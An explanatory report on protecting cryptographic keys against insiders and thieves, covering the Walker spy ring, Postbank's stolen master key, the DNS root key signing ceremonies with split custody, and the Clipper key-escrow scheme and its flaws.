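Some people in the Navy noticed that something was wrong. Soviet spy ships kept turning up at the right time and place to watch exercises and weapons tests. From the early 1970s, Rich Haver, a senior intelligence analyst, saw signs that the Soviets knew things they should not have. He sometimes wondered whether the Navy's communications were secure, but he had no proof that they weren't.

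Smith gives several reasons why such doubts led nowhere. The NSA believed most of the fleet's ciphers could resist codebreakers, and Smith agrees that they probably could. The agency had also designed the procedures for protecting keys, so it may have been reluctant to suspect them. A leak could usually be explained in another way, such as by careless talk on an open telephone line. The Soviets also probably avoided acting on what they read in ways that would reveal the source.

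New cipher equipment for the whole fleet would have been enormously expensive, and nobody would have ordered it on suspicion alone. It would also have achieved little at the time, because Walker and Whitworth worked inside the communications service and could have copied the new keys too.

### How the ring ended

Walker's wife, Barbara, found a grocery bag of classified documents within a year of his first visit to the embassy. The KGB had warned him never to tell his family, but he admitted what he was doing and took her along to a delivery, apparently to make her an accomplice. Barbara threatened many times to report him, and the couple divorced, but she said nothing to the authorities until November 1984, when her daughter Laura persuaded her to call the FBI.

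The agent who interviewed her noted that she drank a large glass of vodka as they talked and was evasive about why she had waited so long. He decided the story needed no follow-up, and his office filed it. A month later a supervisor making a routine check of inactive files read the report and sent it to Norfolk. Investigators there interviewed Laura, tapped Walker's telephones and followed him. On 20 May 1985 they arrested him after he left 127 documents from the *Nimitz* at a roadside drop.

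Whitworth had nearly exposed the ring earlier, in May 1984, when he wrote anonymously to the FBI in San Francisco and hinted at its existence. He lost his nerve, and the agents could not trace him. The KGB did not believe that an ex-wife's call had exposed the ring, and suspected that Western intelligence had recruited a KGB officer.

Smith concludes that the easiest way to exploit secure communications is to recruit an agent inside the system. Walker's case shows how much an insider can supply, since the Soviets got for about $1 million what their codebreakers probably could not have got. The case is weaker evidence that such agents are easy to recruit, because Walker drove to the embassy and asked for money without the KGB having to find or persuade him. Each person he then recruited or told about the spying might expose him, and two of them went to the FBI.

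### Postbank's master key

A bank uses many keys, for PINs, cards and links with other banks. It typically encrypts them all under one master key, which it keeps in a hardware security module. Only the master key then needs the strongest protection, but a thief who has it in readable form, together with the encrypted keys, can decrypt them all. With a PIN key, the thief can then calculate a customer's PIN from the account number, much as Anderson described for British banks.

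*Bank Card "Master Key" Stolen* (Schneier, 2020) reports that someone at Postbank's old data centre in Pretoria printed the bank's master key unencrypted, and that employees then stole it. The story came from the *Sunday Times* of South Africa, which had obtained internal Postbank reports. Packet Storm's *South African bank to replace 12m cards after employees stole master key* makes clear that the employees' guilt was the bank's suspicion, not a court's finding.

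The internal documents, which Finextra quotes, describe a 36-digit code that gives its holder "unfettered access" to the bank's systems, including the power to rewrite account balances. That description probably leaves out a few steps. A key doesn't log anyone in, so the thieves would also have needed a way to reach the bank's systems, which employees would have had.

ITWeb reports losses of R56 million (about $3.2 million) from some 25,000 fraudulent transactions, an average of about R2,240 each. The money came from the cards Postbank uses to pay social grants to between eight and ten million people a month.

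The dates conflict, so it is uncertain how much of this the stolen key made possible. Most accounts put the printing in December 2018. ITWeb counts the frauds from March 2018, while FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key* counts them from March 2019. The Paypers' *PostaBank replaces 12 mln bankcards after data breach* (2020) adds that the key seems to have been exposed in July 2018, when the bank was moving its data centre. If ITWeb is right, either the thieves had the key sooner than most reports say or some of the frauds had another cause. R56 million is best treated as the most this group could have made in the period.

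The bank's own bill was much larger. Anyone who has the master key may be able to work out the secrets behind every card that depends on it, so Postbank had to replace about 12 million cards. One of its reports put the cost at R1 billion:

R1,000 million ÷ R56 million ≈ 18.

On these figures, the bank stood to spend 18 rand on new cards for every rand stolen. The forecast R1 billion works out at only about R83 a card, but the total is high because so many cards relied on a single key. Replacing them would have cost the same even if the thieves had never used the key, because the bank could not prove that every copy was gone.

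Barker and Barker advise against letting anyone see an unprotected private key. The same advice applies to a bank's master key, yet somebody at Postbank was able to put this one on paper. If this happened during the move, it would fit a pattern in Anderson's cases, where people handled keys most carelessly when setting up or restoring equipment. Splitting the key among several custodians is the standard protection against a lone thief.

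### Bribed agents and planted workers

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support agents outside the United States to copy customer records. The agents took names, addresses, images of identity documents and account histories. The theft affected 69,461 customers, according to a filing with the state of Maine. Coinbase said the agents had no access to passwords, private keys or customers' funds.

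The criminals wanted the records so they could pose as Coinbase and talk customers into sending them cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest, and estimated its own costs at $180 million to $400 million. Customers suing over the breach allege that one agent in India received $200 for each record she photographed. The gap between what the agents were paid and the damage is as wide as at Postbank, even though the records they sold could not move money by themselves.

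Coinbase's monitoring had caught some of the agents looking up records without a reason, and the company had dismissed them months before the ransom demand arrived, but it did not yet know the size of the operation. The Maine filing dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and its discovery to 11 May 2025, four and a half months later.

North Korea instead gets its own people hired. Its programmers apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, and helpers in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running so the workers appear to be local. Christina Chapman kept a house full of these laptops in Arizona. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that placed workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

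Most of these workers seem to want the salary, but some also steal. A US indictment made public in June 2025 alleges that a North Korean at a blockchain company in Atlanta altered the code that controlled its digital assets and took about $740,000. He had worked there for more than a year. KnowBe4, a company that trains office staff to resist deception, caught one more quickly in July 2024. Its new programmer had passed four video interviews and a background check. He began loading malicious software as soon as his laptop arrived, and the security team cut the machine off within about half an hour.

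### Motive, vetting and detection

Money is the common thread. Walker talked of his contempt for the Cold War, but he went to the embassy when his bar was losing money. Ruder describes a run of four servicemen in 1982 and 1983 who contacted the Soviets or planned to, nearly all of them short of cash:

- Horton, who spoke of bankruptcy, claimed to be researching a novel.
- Brian Slavens, an 18-year-old Marine, deserted and offered to sell what he knew about his base in Alaska. The Soviets told him to think again.
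- Hans Wold photographed a secret document on satellites to pay for a trip to see his fiancée in the Philippines. The pictures were out of focus.
- Alan Coberly, another deserter, visited the Soviet embassy in Manila and had nothing to sell.

None of them needed persuading. Volunteers are cheap for a buyer of secrets, but they are unreliable and most have nothing valuable to sell. Walker was exceptional because he volunteered while holding keys. An adversary who wanted a particular key could not wait for its custodian to run short of money. They would have to look for someone in trouble or create the trouble. That is slower, and the prices paid in these cases are a poor guide to its cost.

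Vetting did not distinguish Walker from his honest colleagues. He held a top-secret cryptographic clearance and passed the psychological screening for people who work around nuclear weapons. His performance reports were uniformly excellent, and so were those of Whitworth, who became a model sailor after he started spying. Walker fell into debt years after he was first cleared, and he later forged papers showing that the Navy had renewed his clearance.

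Heath found the Navy's checks on its personnel cursory, often late and based largely on hunches. More such checks might have made things worse. Ruder argues that routine background investigations swamped the Navy's counterintelligence staff in the early Cold War and left them little time to look for spies, and he links this to the Walker case. Even a properly done background check can miss a planted worker who uses a stolen identity, because the name belongs to a real person with a clean record. No study cited here measures how many would-be thieves vetting deters or turns away, so these cases show that vetting can fail but not how often.

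Ruder reports better results from helping people with the problems that lead them to sell secrets. In 1979 the Navy opened a reorganised family centre at Norfolk, with services including financial counselling. The centre was meant to keep sailors from leaving, but Ruder believes it also prevented some crises of the kind that had driven men like Walker to espionage. He gives no figures to support this.

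The time to discovery ranges from half an hour at KnowBe4 to more than 17 years for Walker. The difference has a lot to do with what the insider did. Malicious software on a monitored laptop sets off an alarm, and a support agent who opens hundreds of records can too, but photographing a key card doesn't. People who copied on paper or film were usually discovered through someone they knew or when they tried to sell the copies. The FBI already knew of Horton's approach to the embassy, Slavens's father reported him, and customs officers found Soviet addresses in Coberly's luggage. Ruder credits the discreet sharing of sensitive intelligence among agencies and allies with exposing more than half of the Navy's known traitors.

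All of this evidence comes from insiders who were caught, and they are unlikely to be typical. NCISA History (2019), on the Navy's investigative service, notes that for years the US government put assessing the damage from espionage ahead of prosecuting it, so the public heard little about spies until a series of cases that peaked in 1985. Ruder thinks that part of the rise in the early 1980s came from investigators looking harder. Insiders who told no relatives, sold to a careful buyer and stopped in time are missing from the record, so the known cases make insiders look clumsier and more quickly detected than they are as a group. Walker himself almost escaped detection. He had retired from the Navy nine years before his arrest, and the only report that named him had spent a month in an FBI file marked for no further action.

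## The internet's root key: hardware modules and split custody

The best-documented example of a key split among several custodians is the one that signs the root of the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. The organisation that manages this key publishes its rules, names its custodians and films them at work.

### What the root key protects

Most people's internet provider runs a resolver for them, a program that finds a website's address in stages. For example.com, it queries a root server for the location of the .com servers, queries one of those for the location of example.com's own server, and then queries that server for the address. In the original design, the resolver had no way to check whether an answer was genuine. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) mentions phishing and redirected e-mail as possible results of forged answers. The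 attacker who sent Iranians to a false Google site in 2011 probably used forged DNS answers.

An extension called DNSSEC adds a chain of signatures. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) looks after the key at the top. A company called Public Technical Identifiers performs IANA's work, and IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) describes it as an affiliate of ICANN, the US non-profit body that coordinates internet names. The chain for example.com runs as follows:

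1. IANA uses the private root key to sign a short list of keys. The list includes a working key belonging to Verisign, the US company that maintains the root's data.
2. Verisign uses the working key to sign a record that identifies the key for .com.
3. The operator of .com signs a record that identifies the key for example.com.
4. The owner of example.com signs the address itself.

The resolver stores a copy of the public root key and accepts it without further proof, much as a browser accepts a root certificate.

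A thief with a copy of the private root key could sign a list containing his own working key and build a false chain for any name on the internet. He would still have to deliver the forged answers, for instance by controlling a network his victims use. To imitate a secure website, he would also need a certificate. He might trick a certificate authority into issuing one, because CAs often use DNS to check that an applicant controls a domain.

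The root key is less powerful than its reputation suggests. It encrypts nothing, so a thief could not use it to read recorded messages. Many domains have no DNSSEC signatures and many resolvers do not check them, and in those cases a forger does not need the key.

### Inside a hardware security module

IANA keeps the root key in hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM creates the key itself, using random bits that it collects from electronic noise in its circuits. The root key uses the RSA method, so the module picks two large prime numbers at random and multiplies them. The product, which is 2,048 bits long, becomes part of the public key, while the primes stay inside the module.

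Careful custody can't protect a key if this step goes wrong. In October 2026 a researcher showed that eight signing keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA, were tiny numbers. A proper key of that type is a random number more than 100 digits long. Hackaday reports that one of eMudhra's was 4 and the other seven ranged from 56 to 237. Anyone could have found them by working out the public keys for 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched a published certificate. The keys had been exposed since April 2025. Google blocked the certificates in Chrome within two hours of the report and Mozilla blocked them within three. The public logs contain no sign of misuse.

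The people who watch IANA create a root key cannot spot a bad random number by eye, so they rely on laboratories that test hardware security modules (HSMs) against FIPS 140, a US government standard. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires a tested module, or one still under review for the newest version of the standard.

The module also has to back up the signing key without revealing it. It encrypts, or "wraps", the key with a second key and exports only the encrypted copy. With its older modules, IANA puts the wrapped key on two smartcards for each of its sites. A stolen smartcard is useless without the wrapping key. With newer modules, IANA copies the key to dedicated backup modules. Staff seal the copies in numbered, tamper-evident bags and carry them to the other site by hand. IANA does not put a new key into service until every copy has arrived. If staff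 lose track of any copy in transit, the policy requires them to treat the key as compromised and never use it.

If someone tries to open the device, sensors in the casing trigger a circuit that erases the unencrypted keys. Level 4, the highest level of the older FIPS standard, requires the protective layer to detect an attempt to get in from any direction. Since 2024 IANA has also accepted modules at level 3 of the newer standard. Level 3 requires less protection against physical attack, so these modules depend more on the safes and locked rooms around them.

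To activate a module, IANA's operators must insert three of seven smartcards, one at a time. The cards' PIN is 11223344, which IANA prints in its public policy. A secret PIN would probably add little security, because the cards stay in locked boxes inside a safe, and the operators might forget it.

Once active, the module accepts data from a computer, signs it with the private key and returns the signature. It can check that the operators have identified themselves and that the key is the right kind for the job, but it can't detect whether an authorised request is fraudulent. This is why DigiNotar's activated HSM signed an intruder's certificates, and IANA's would likewise sign a false list of root keys. IANA limits each signature on the list to 21 days, but the people and software preparing the request have to apply that limit.

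HSMs also run software, which can have flaws. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, security researchers at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, told the Black Hat conference how they had taken over a model used by banks and cloud companies. Without an operator's card or password, they sent it malformed commands that overran its memory and let them run their own program inside. The program could read out every key in the module, along with the administrators' credentials. A flaw in how the module checked updates also let them install altered software that survived later updates. They had warned the manufacturer before the talk, and it issued fixes.

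An attacker who can already send commands to a module with such a flaw has no reason to target its operators. IANA's modules are harder to reach because staff keep them switched off in a safe and connect them only to a laptop that is never online. An attacker would have to hide the malformed commands in something the staff bring to the laptop.

### How to share a secret

The wrapping key also needs a backup, because the wrapped copies are useless without it. Giving a spare to one person would recreate the lone-insider problem. Cutting the key into pieces is not much better, because anyone with half of a 128-bit key has only 2^64 possibilities left to try, and losing one piece destroys the key.

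Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard solution in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not. If a dealer wants any two of three custodians to be able to rebuild a secret number, she draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each custodian a different point on the line.

In a small example, the secret is 7 and all the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The dealer picks a slope at random from 0 to 10. If she picks 3, the line is y = 7 + 3x.

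| Custodian (x) | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 |

Custodians 1 and 2 can rebuild the secret by first finding the slope. It is 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. They then step back from x = 1 to x = 0:

10 − 3 = 7.

On his own, Custodian 1 knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10, modulo 11. If the secret is 0, the slope is 10. If the secret is 1, the slope is 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven secrets are as likely as they were before Custodian 1 received his share. A faster computer would not help him, because his share contains no information about the secret.

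A threshold of k custodians needs a curve with k − 1 random coefficients in place of the single slope. IANA's wrapping key has a threshold of five out of seven, so its curve has four:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴.

Four shareholders who pooled their shares would still know nothing about s, the secret.

Secret sharing has two weak points, because the dealer who splits the secret knows all of it, and so does whoever later combines the shares. IANA has a hardware security module (HSM) do both jobs, so no person sees the key.

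A higher threshold makes theft harder and accidental loss more likely. If five of seven shares are required, losing three leaves too few to rebuild the key. IANA therefore checks once a year that every shareholder still has theirs. If some are missing, staff can issue a new set as long as a working module still contains the wrapping key.

### Who holds what

IANA keeps the modules at two sites, one in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and a complete replica in Culpeper, Virginia. It recruits the custodians from the internet's technical community and calls them Trusted Community Representatives. They are unpaid, though IANA can cover their travel. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone who works for ICANN, Public Technical Identifiers or Verisign, the organisations that run the root.

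| Role | Number | What each person holds | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic officer | 7 for each site | A metal key to a deposit box, which contains a smartcard | 3 of 7, for every use of the root key |
| Recovery key shareholder | 7 | A smartcard with a share of the wrapping key | 5 of 7, after a disaster |

Neither group can use the root key by itself. Three officers who met in secret would have only three metal keys to boxes locked in a safe in a guarded building. Five recovery shareholders could rebuild the wrapping key, but the backups it decrypts are also locked in the safes.

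IANA's own employees control the doors and safes, and their access is split too. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes five levels of security around the equipment. A system administrator may pass the first three alone, but needs an internal witness to enter the ceremony room. The system administrator needs both the witness and the ceremony administrator, who runs the proceedings, to enter the safe room beyond it.

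IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks custodians to keep their travel documents valid and to renew their background checks every five years. In an emergency they may have two or three days to reach a site. An officer who suspects that someone has tampered with a deposit-box key must report it immediately.

### A signing ceremony

IANA normally holds four ceremonies a year. Each one produces signatures for several months ahead, so the root key can spend the rest of the time locked away. IANA posts a detailed script beforehand, and it runs roughly like this:

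1. The participants sign in. The ceremony administrator reads out each step, and the internal witness notes the time and any departure from the script.
2. Staff open the first safe. Each officer unlocks a deposit box, with a staff member turning a second key, and takes out a smartcard in a sealed bag. They compare the number on the bag with the record of the previous ceremony.
3. Staff open the second safe and take out an HSM and a laptop that has no hard disk and no network connection.
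4. Three officers' cards activate the module. The officers have to stay for as long as it is active.
5. The administrator loads a file from Verisign, which lists the working keys it plans to use in the coming months. The laptop calculates the file's hash. A Verisign representative reads out the hash of the original, and everyone checks that the two match.
6. The module signs the lists, and the administrator copies the signatures for Verisign.
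7. Staff switch the module off, seal everything in new bags and lock the safes.

According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020), the keysigning ceremony takes a few hours, everyone checks each step, and anyone can watch a live video stream. IANA publishes the records afterwards. Foley (2026), who manages the keys at IANA, announced the records of the sixtieth ceremony in February 2026.

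The fifth step checks where a request came from, which the HSM cannot do. But the hash shows only that the file is the one Verisign sent. If someone at Verisign had secretly added to that file a working key that an attacker also held, three honest officers would watch the module sign it and correctly report that the ceremony had followed the script.

The ceremony protects the top of the chain very well, which mostly gives attackers a reason to start lower down. An attacker could steal Verisign's working key, which is in regular use and signs the root's data directly. An attacker who wanted only one domain could target the company that registers it, where a support agent may be able to change the domain's records.

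### A jammed safe, then a pandemic

The fortieth ceremony was due in El Segundo on 12 February 2020. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance found that a lock on one of the two safes would not retract. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the contents were in no danger, but some officers had already flown in. Kim Davies, who runs the IANA functions, said the ceremony might move to the Virginia site. The Register (2020) reports that IANA instead hired a specialist locksmith, who drilled out the lock.

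The work began on Friday morning and took until Saturday afternoon. Davies reported in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that staff were fitting a new lock and planned to begin the ceremony at about four that afternoon, local time, about three days late. Internet users noticed nothing, because the signatures from the previous ceremony were valid for weeks more. The signatures from the February ceremony were valid until the end of June (InfoQ, 2020).

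Two months later the officers could not travel because of the pandemic. On 26 March Davies set out several ways to hold the next ceremony without them, including having officers send in their deposit-box keys or having staff drill the boxes open. On the mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the cards without their custodians would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

IANA chose the gentler option. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes how four representatives handed over their keys and a minimum number of staff met in El Segundo on 23 April to act in their place. IANA also changed its policy that month so that one ceremony could produce signatures further ahead than usual. It would keep the extra signatures under guard and release them to Verisign when needed.

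These two episodes reveal more about the officers' real power than the three-of-seven rule does. A locksmith can open the safe, a drill can open the boxes, and the PIN is public. On 23 April 2020, ICANN's staff had everything they needed to use the root key without any outsider in the room. Secret sharing makes recovery mathematically impossible with only four recovery shareholders, but only the safe, the boxes and procedure prevent the staff from using the key without the officers.

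The officers do provide a good chance that someone would notice tampering. Staff who secretly drilled the boxes would have to get past cameras and colleagues, then explain the broken seals to seven outsiders at the next ceremony. IANA's policy calls "undetected" theft or misuse of the key completely unacceptable, and the design is largely aimed at detection.

### The key change of October 2026

Changing the root key limits how long an undetected thief could use a stolen copy. The change is awkward because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new public key before the old key stops signing. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the intended life of a root key as about five years, but the last one signed for eight, from 11 October 2018 to 11 October 2026.

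*The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels of Verisign and Arends of ICANN, attributes the delay partly to the pandemic and partly to the HSMs. IANA generated a replacement key in April 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs that held it. A year later, IANA generated another key, KSK-2024, on equipment from a different manufacturer.

According to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA published the new key, KSK-2024, in January 2025, and resolvers that update themselves began to trust it in February. The delay occurred because these resolvers accept a new key only if the old one has signed it and only after they have seen it for 30 days. The waiting period also protects against theft of the old key, because a thief would have to keep up the deception for a month to introduce a key of his own.

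ICANN reported that by July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that disclose which keys they trust had the new key. This figure excludes the many resolvers that don't disclose their keys.

IANA switched to the new key on 11 October as planned, and four days later ICANN announced that the change was complete. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, adds that ICANN had heard of some affected systems and was assessing them. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, from the German newsletter Domain Brief, gives two examples. An administrator reports that mail stopped moving on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and the owner of an Asus router found that it had only the old key. No major disruption had come to light in the first days.

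Resolvers will keep accepting the old key's signatures until IANA revokes it on 11 January 2027, so for three months a thief could use a copy of either key. IANA now aims to change the key every three years and to publish each successor about two years early, which would give it a trusted spare in an emergency.

### Named custodians or secret ones

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists every custodian since 2010 by name, country and year of appointment. IANA publishes nothing else about them, but they are well-known engineers, and an attacker could find most of their employers and photographs in an afternoon. The attacker would also know roughly when and where they will travel. Four of the current 21 have served since 2010, long enough for an attacker to cultivate them.

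Keeping the names secret would take away that head start, but it would do less against insiders, who would know the names anyway. It would also prevent outsiders from checking that the custodians exist, that they are independent of ICANN, or that the same three friends don't attend every time. The officers are there mainly as witnesses, and people who have to take the result on trust have little reason to rely on witnesses they can't identify.

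The list also shows that the seven officers for each site live in seven different countries. A criminal would therefore have to work in at least three countries to coerce or bribe enough of them, and would still need to get into the building. Spreading the officers out gives much less protection against the US government. Both sites, all the officers' smartcards and the organisations that run the root are in the United States, so a court order to ICANN would not need to reach officers in Sweden or Mauritius. Publicity is a better defence against such an order, because it would be hard to carry out quietly at a ceremony that outsiders attend and anyone can watch.

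Publishing the custodians' names seems the right choice for the root key, because each custodian can do little alone and acts in public. The case is weaker for the recovery shareholders, who keep their own cards and rarely attend ceremonies, but an attacker would still need cards from five of them and a wrapped backup from a safe. A person who keeps a whole key at home lacks this protection and would be wise not to advertise it.

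There seems to be no public record of anyone trying to bribe, deceive or threaten a root-key custodian. IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive annual audits of the root key without an exception. Auditors can confirm that people followed the procedures, but they cannot test how three officers would respond to threats against their families.

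## Clipper, BitLocker and iCloud: keys held for recovery or for the state

The root key's custodians are there to prevent its misuse. In key escrow, a custodian's job is to keep a copy of a key, or the means to rebuild it, and release it to someone who presents the right authorisation, such as a customer who has forgotten a password or a police officer with a warrant.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the cipher banks used. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that the US government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it, partly by agreeing to buy many of the new devices at more than $1,000 each.

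In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant chip that ran Skipjack, a secret cipher with an 80-bit key. Nobody had to use the chip, but US law treated encryption as a munition and required a licence for its export. Manufacturers who chose Clipper would be free to sell abroad.

Each chip had its own permanent "unit key", and the government kept a copy split into two halves. The U.S. Department of Justice (1994) chose NIST to hold one half and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division to hold the other. To split the four-digit binary key 1011, for example, an official would pick a random number such as 0110 as the first half. The second half has a 1 wherever the key and the first half differ, which gives 1101. Comparing the two halves in the same way gives back 1011. As with the root key's shares, one half alone contains no information about the key.

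At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a fresh session key. Each chip then sent a "law enforcement access field" of 128 bits along with the call:

| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the chip | 32 bits | Tells police which unit key to request |
| Session key, encrypted under the unit key | 80 bits | Lets police decrypt the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip check that the field is valid |

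The chip encrypted the whole field under a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a valid field.

Police who recorded an encrypted call would use the family key to read the serial number, then ask both agencies for their halves of that chip's unit key. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) required investigators to send each agency a certification that named the official responsible, identified the legal authority for the wiretap (for instance, by a court's docket number), and gave the date the wiretap had to end. On receiving it, each agency had to release its half.

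A government lawyer also had to confirm the request in writing, but only "as soon thereafter as practicable", so the agencies could release the key halves before the confirmation arrived. The agencies did not have to see the court order. Investigators would combine the halves inside a decryption device, which had to stop decrypting that chip's calls when the wiretap ended. If officials broke these rules, the person they had wiretapped could not use the breach to keep otherwise lawful evidence out of court.

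Splitting the key between two agencies protected it well against one corrupt clerk, but much less against a forged certification, because both agencies would receive the same document and neither had to check it with a court. The split also gave little protection against the government itself, since both agencies belonged to the executive branch.

### A checksum that was too short

The NSA gave Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, prototype computer encryption cards built around a later version of the chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. His paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994), showed that users could keep the cipher and disable the government's access without involving the escrow agents.

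The weakness was that the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify that the encrypted session key in the field was the right one. It could only decrypt the field with the family key and test the checksum. Blaze tried reusing an old field and changing single bits of a valid one, and the card rejected both. But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one in 65,536 random 128-bit strings passes.

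A sender could therefore generate random strings and test each one on his own card until it accepted one. Each test took about 38 milliseconds:

65,536 tests × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes.

The receiver's card would accept the forged field and decrypt the message normally. Police who decrypted the field would find a meaningless serial number and key.

A 42-minute delay is too long for a telephone call, but Blaze built a working file-storage program that ran the search in the background, where users would hardly notice it. Sixty cards working together would have cut the average search time to under 45 seconds. If both parties wanted to evade the government, they did not need to search at all. The receiver could have his own card generate a valid field and feed it back to the same card, so the sender never had to transmit one.

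A 32-bit checksum would have made the search impractical, because the same card would have needed about five years to forge one field. The 128-bit field had no spare room, but Blaze suggested making space by leaving out 16 bits of the session key. Police could then have found the missing bits by trying all 65,536 possibilities.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said that government researchers had known users could disable the access field and had accepted the risk. It argued that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a different device or a second layer of encryption. That was probably true, but it strengthened an older objection to the scheme, that the people it was meant to catch could easily avoid it.

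When NIST asked for comments on the proposed standard, nearly all of the 298 replies from companies and individuals opposed it, although one campaign group had forwarded 225 of them. Some objected that criminals were unlikely to use a cipher the government could read. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) answered that the administration wanted to make escrowed devices widely available and affordable. The plan depended on the devices becoming so common that criminals would buy them too.

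Frankel and Yung described further attacks on Clipper and rival designs in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without its technical flaws. The database of unit keys would have been an attractive target, and customers had little reason to buy a special chip when ordinary software could encrypt data at almost no cost. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. AT&T was the only company to release a full product based on it.

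The government then tried to get escrow into software through its export rules. In 1995 NIST invited companies to discuss looser controls on escrowed software with keys of up to 64 bits. The Bureau of Export Administration (1996) offered favourable treatment to exporters of escrowed products if they first named a key holder acceptable to the Commerce Department. The United States relaxed its export rules in 2000, and the campaign for escrow ended.

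### The argument over access

Governments argue for escrow because even a well-founded court order letting police read a suspect's messages achieves nothing if nobody can decrypt them. Supporters also point out that people lose keys, and that a business can lose its records if the only employee who knows a password dies.

The second argument applies mainly to stored data. Customers have their own reason to want a spare key for a disk or a backup. Nobody needs to recover the key to a telephone call, because the callers can call again, so escrow for live conversations mostly serves the state.

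The debate returned in 2014 and 2015. James Comey, then director of the FBI, wanted companies to design a "front door" for investigators with court orders. David Cameron, the British prime minister, wanted the government to be able to read any communication with a warrant signed by the home secretary. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze and Ross Anderson, responded in a report, *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Many of them had examined the earlier proposals in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997).

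They accept that police may carry out lawful surveillance. Their objections concern what companies would have to build:

- **Old messages would become readable.** Many services use a fresh key for each conversation and delete it afterwards, a practice called forward secrecy. A thief who later steals the server's main key can't decrypt earlier messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep a way of decrypting them. The Soviets benefited from this kind of weakness when they used Walker's old key lists on signals they had recorded.
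- **Software would become more complicated.** Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test the access feature, and police would normally want to use it secretly, which makes thorough testing difficult.
- **The access keys would attract thieves.** Anyone who stole them could read whatever the police could read. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but police want access quickly. IANA can take its root key out of a safe four times a year because it knows months ahead when it will need it. A kidnapping investigator does not.
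- **Other governments would demand the same access.** A British company whose messaging app had users in China would have to decide whether to give Chinese police what it gave British police.

The argument about theft has the most direct support. Abelson and colleagues cite Chinese agents who hacked into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which Chinese agents the United States was watching. The case shows that foreign intelligence services target the systems companies use to handle police requests, though not how often they would succeed against a carefully protected store of keys.

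The critics also argue that police can cope without guaranteed access. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and that all of them might be useless. That did not happen. According to Blaze, investigators met encryption in only six of the 3,194 US wiretaps reported for 2010, and it did not stop them from getting the evidence in any of the six.

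These figures predate default encryption on most messaging services. They also omit any wiretap that police did not request because they expected it to be useless. They are good evidence that the early predictions were wrong, but they are little help in estimating how much evidence police lose now.

### Britain's proposal for a silent participant

Abelson and colleagues complained that governments had never described the access they wanted in enough detail to analyse. Levy and Robinson (2018), two senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, partly answer this complaint in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*. They accept much of the critics' case, calling a global escrow system under government control "catastrophically dumb" and conceding that police can't expect access every time.

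Levy and Robinson suggest that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation. In many services, the company tells each phone which other devices belong to the conversation. If it adds the investigator's device and suppresses the usual notification, the suspect's phone encrypts each message for the investigator as well. This doesn't require anyone to weaken the cipher or store a master key. They also want a person at the company to take part in every request, so that a government could not use the method on millions of people at once.

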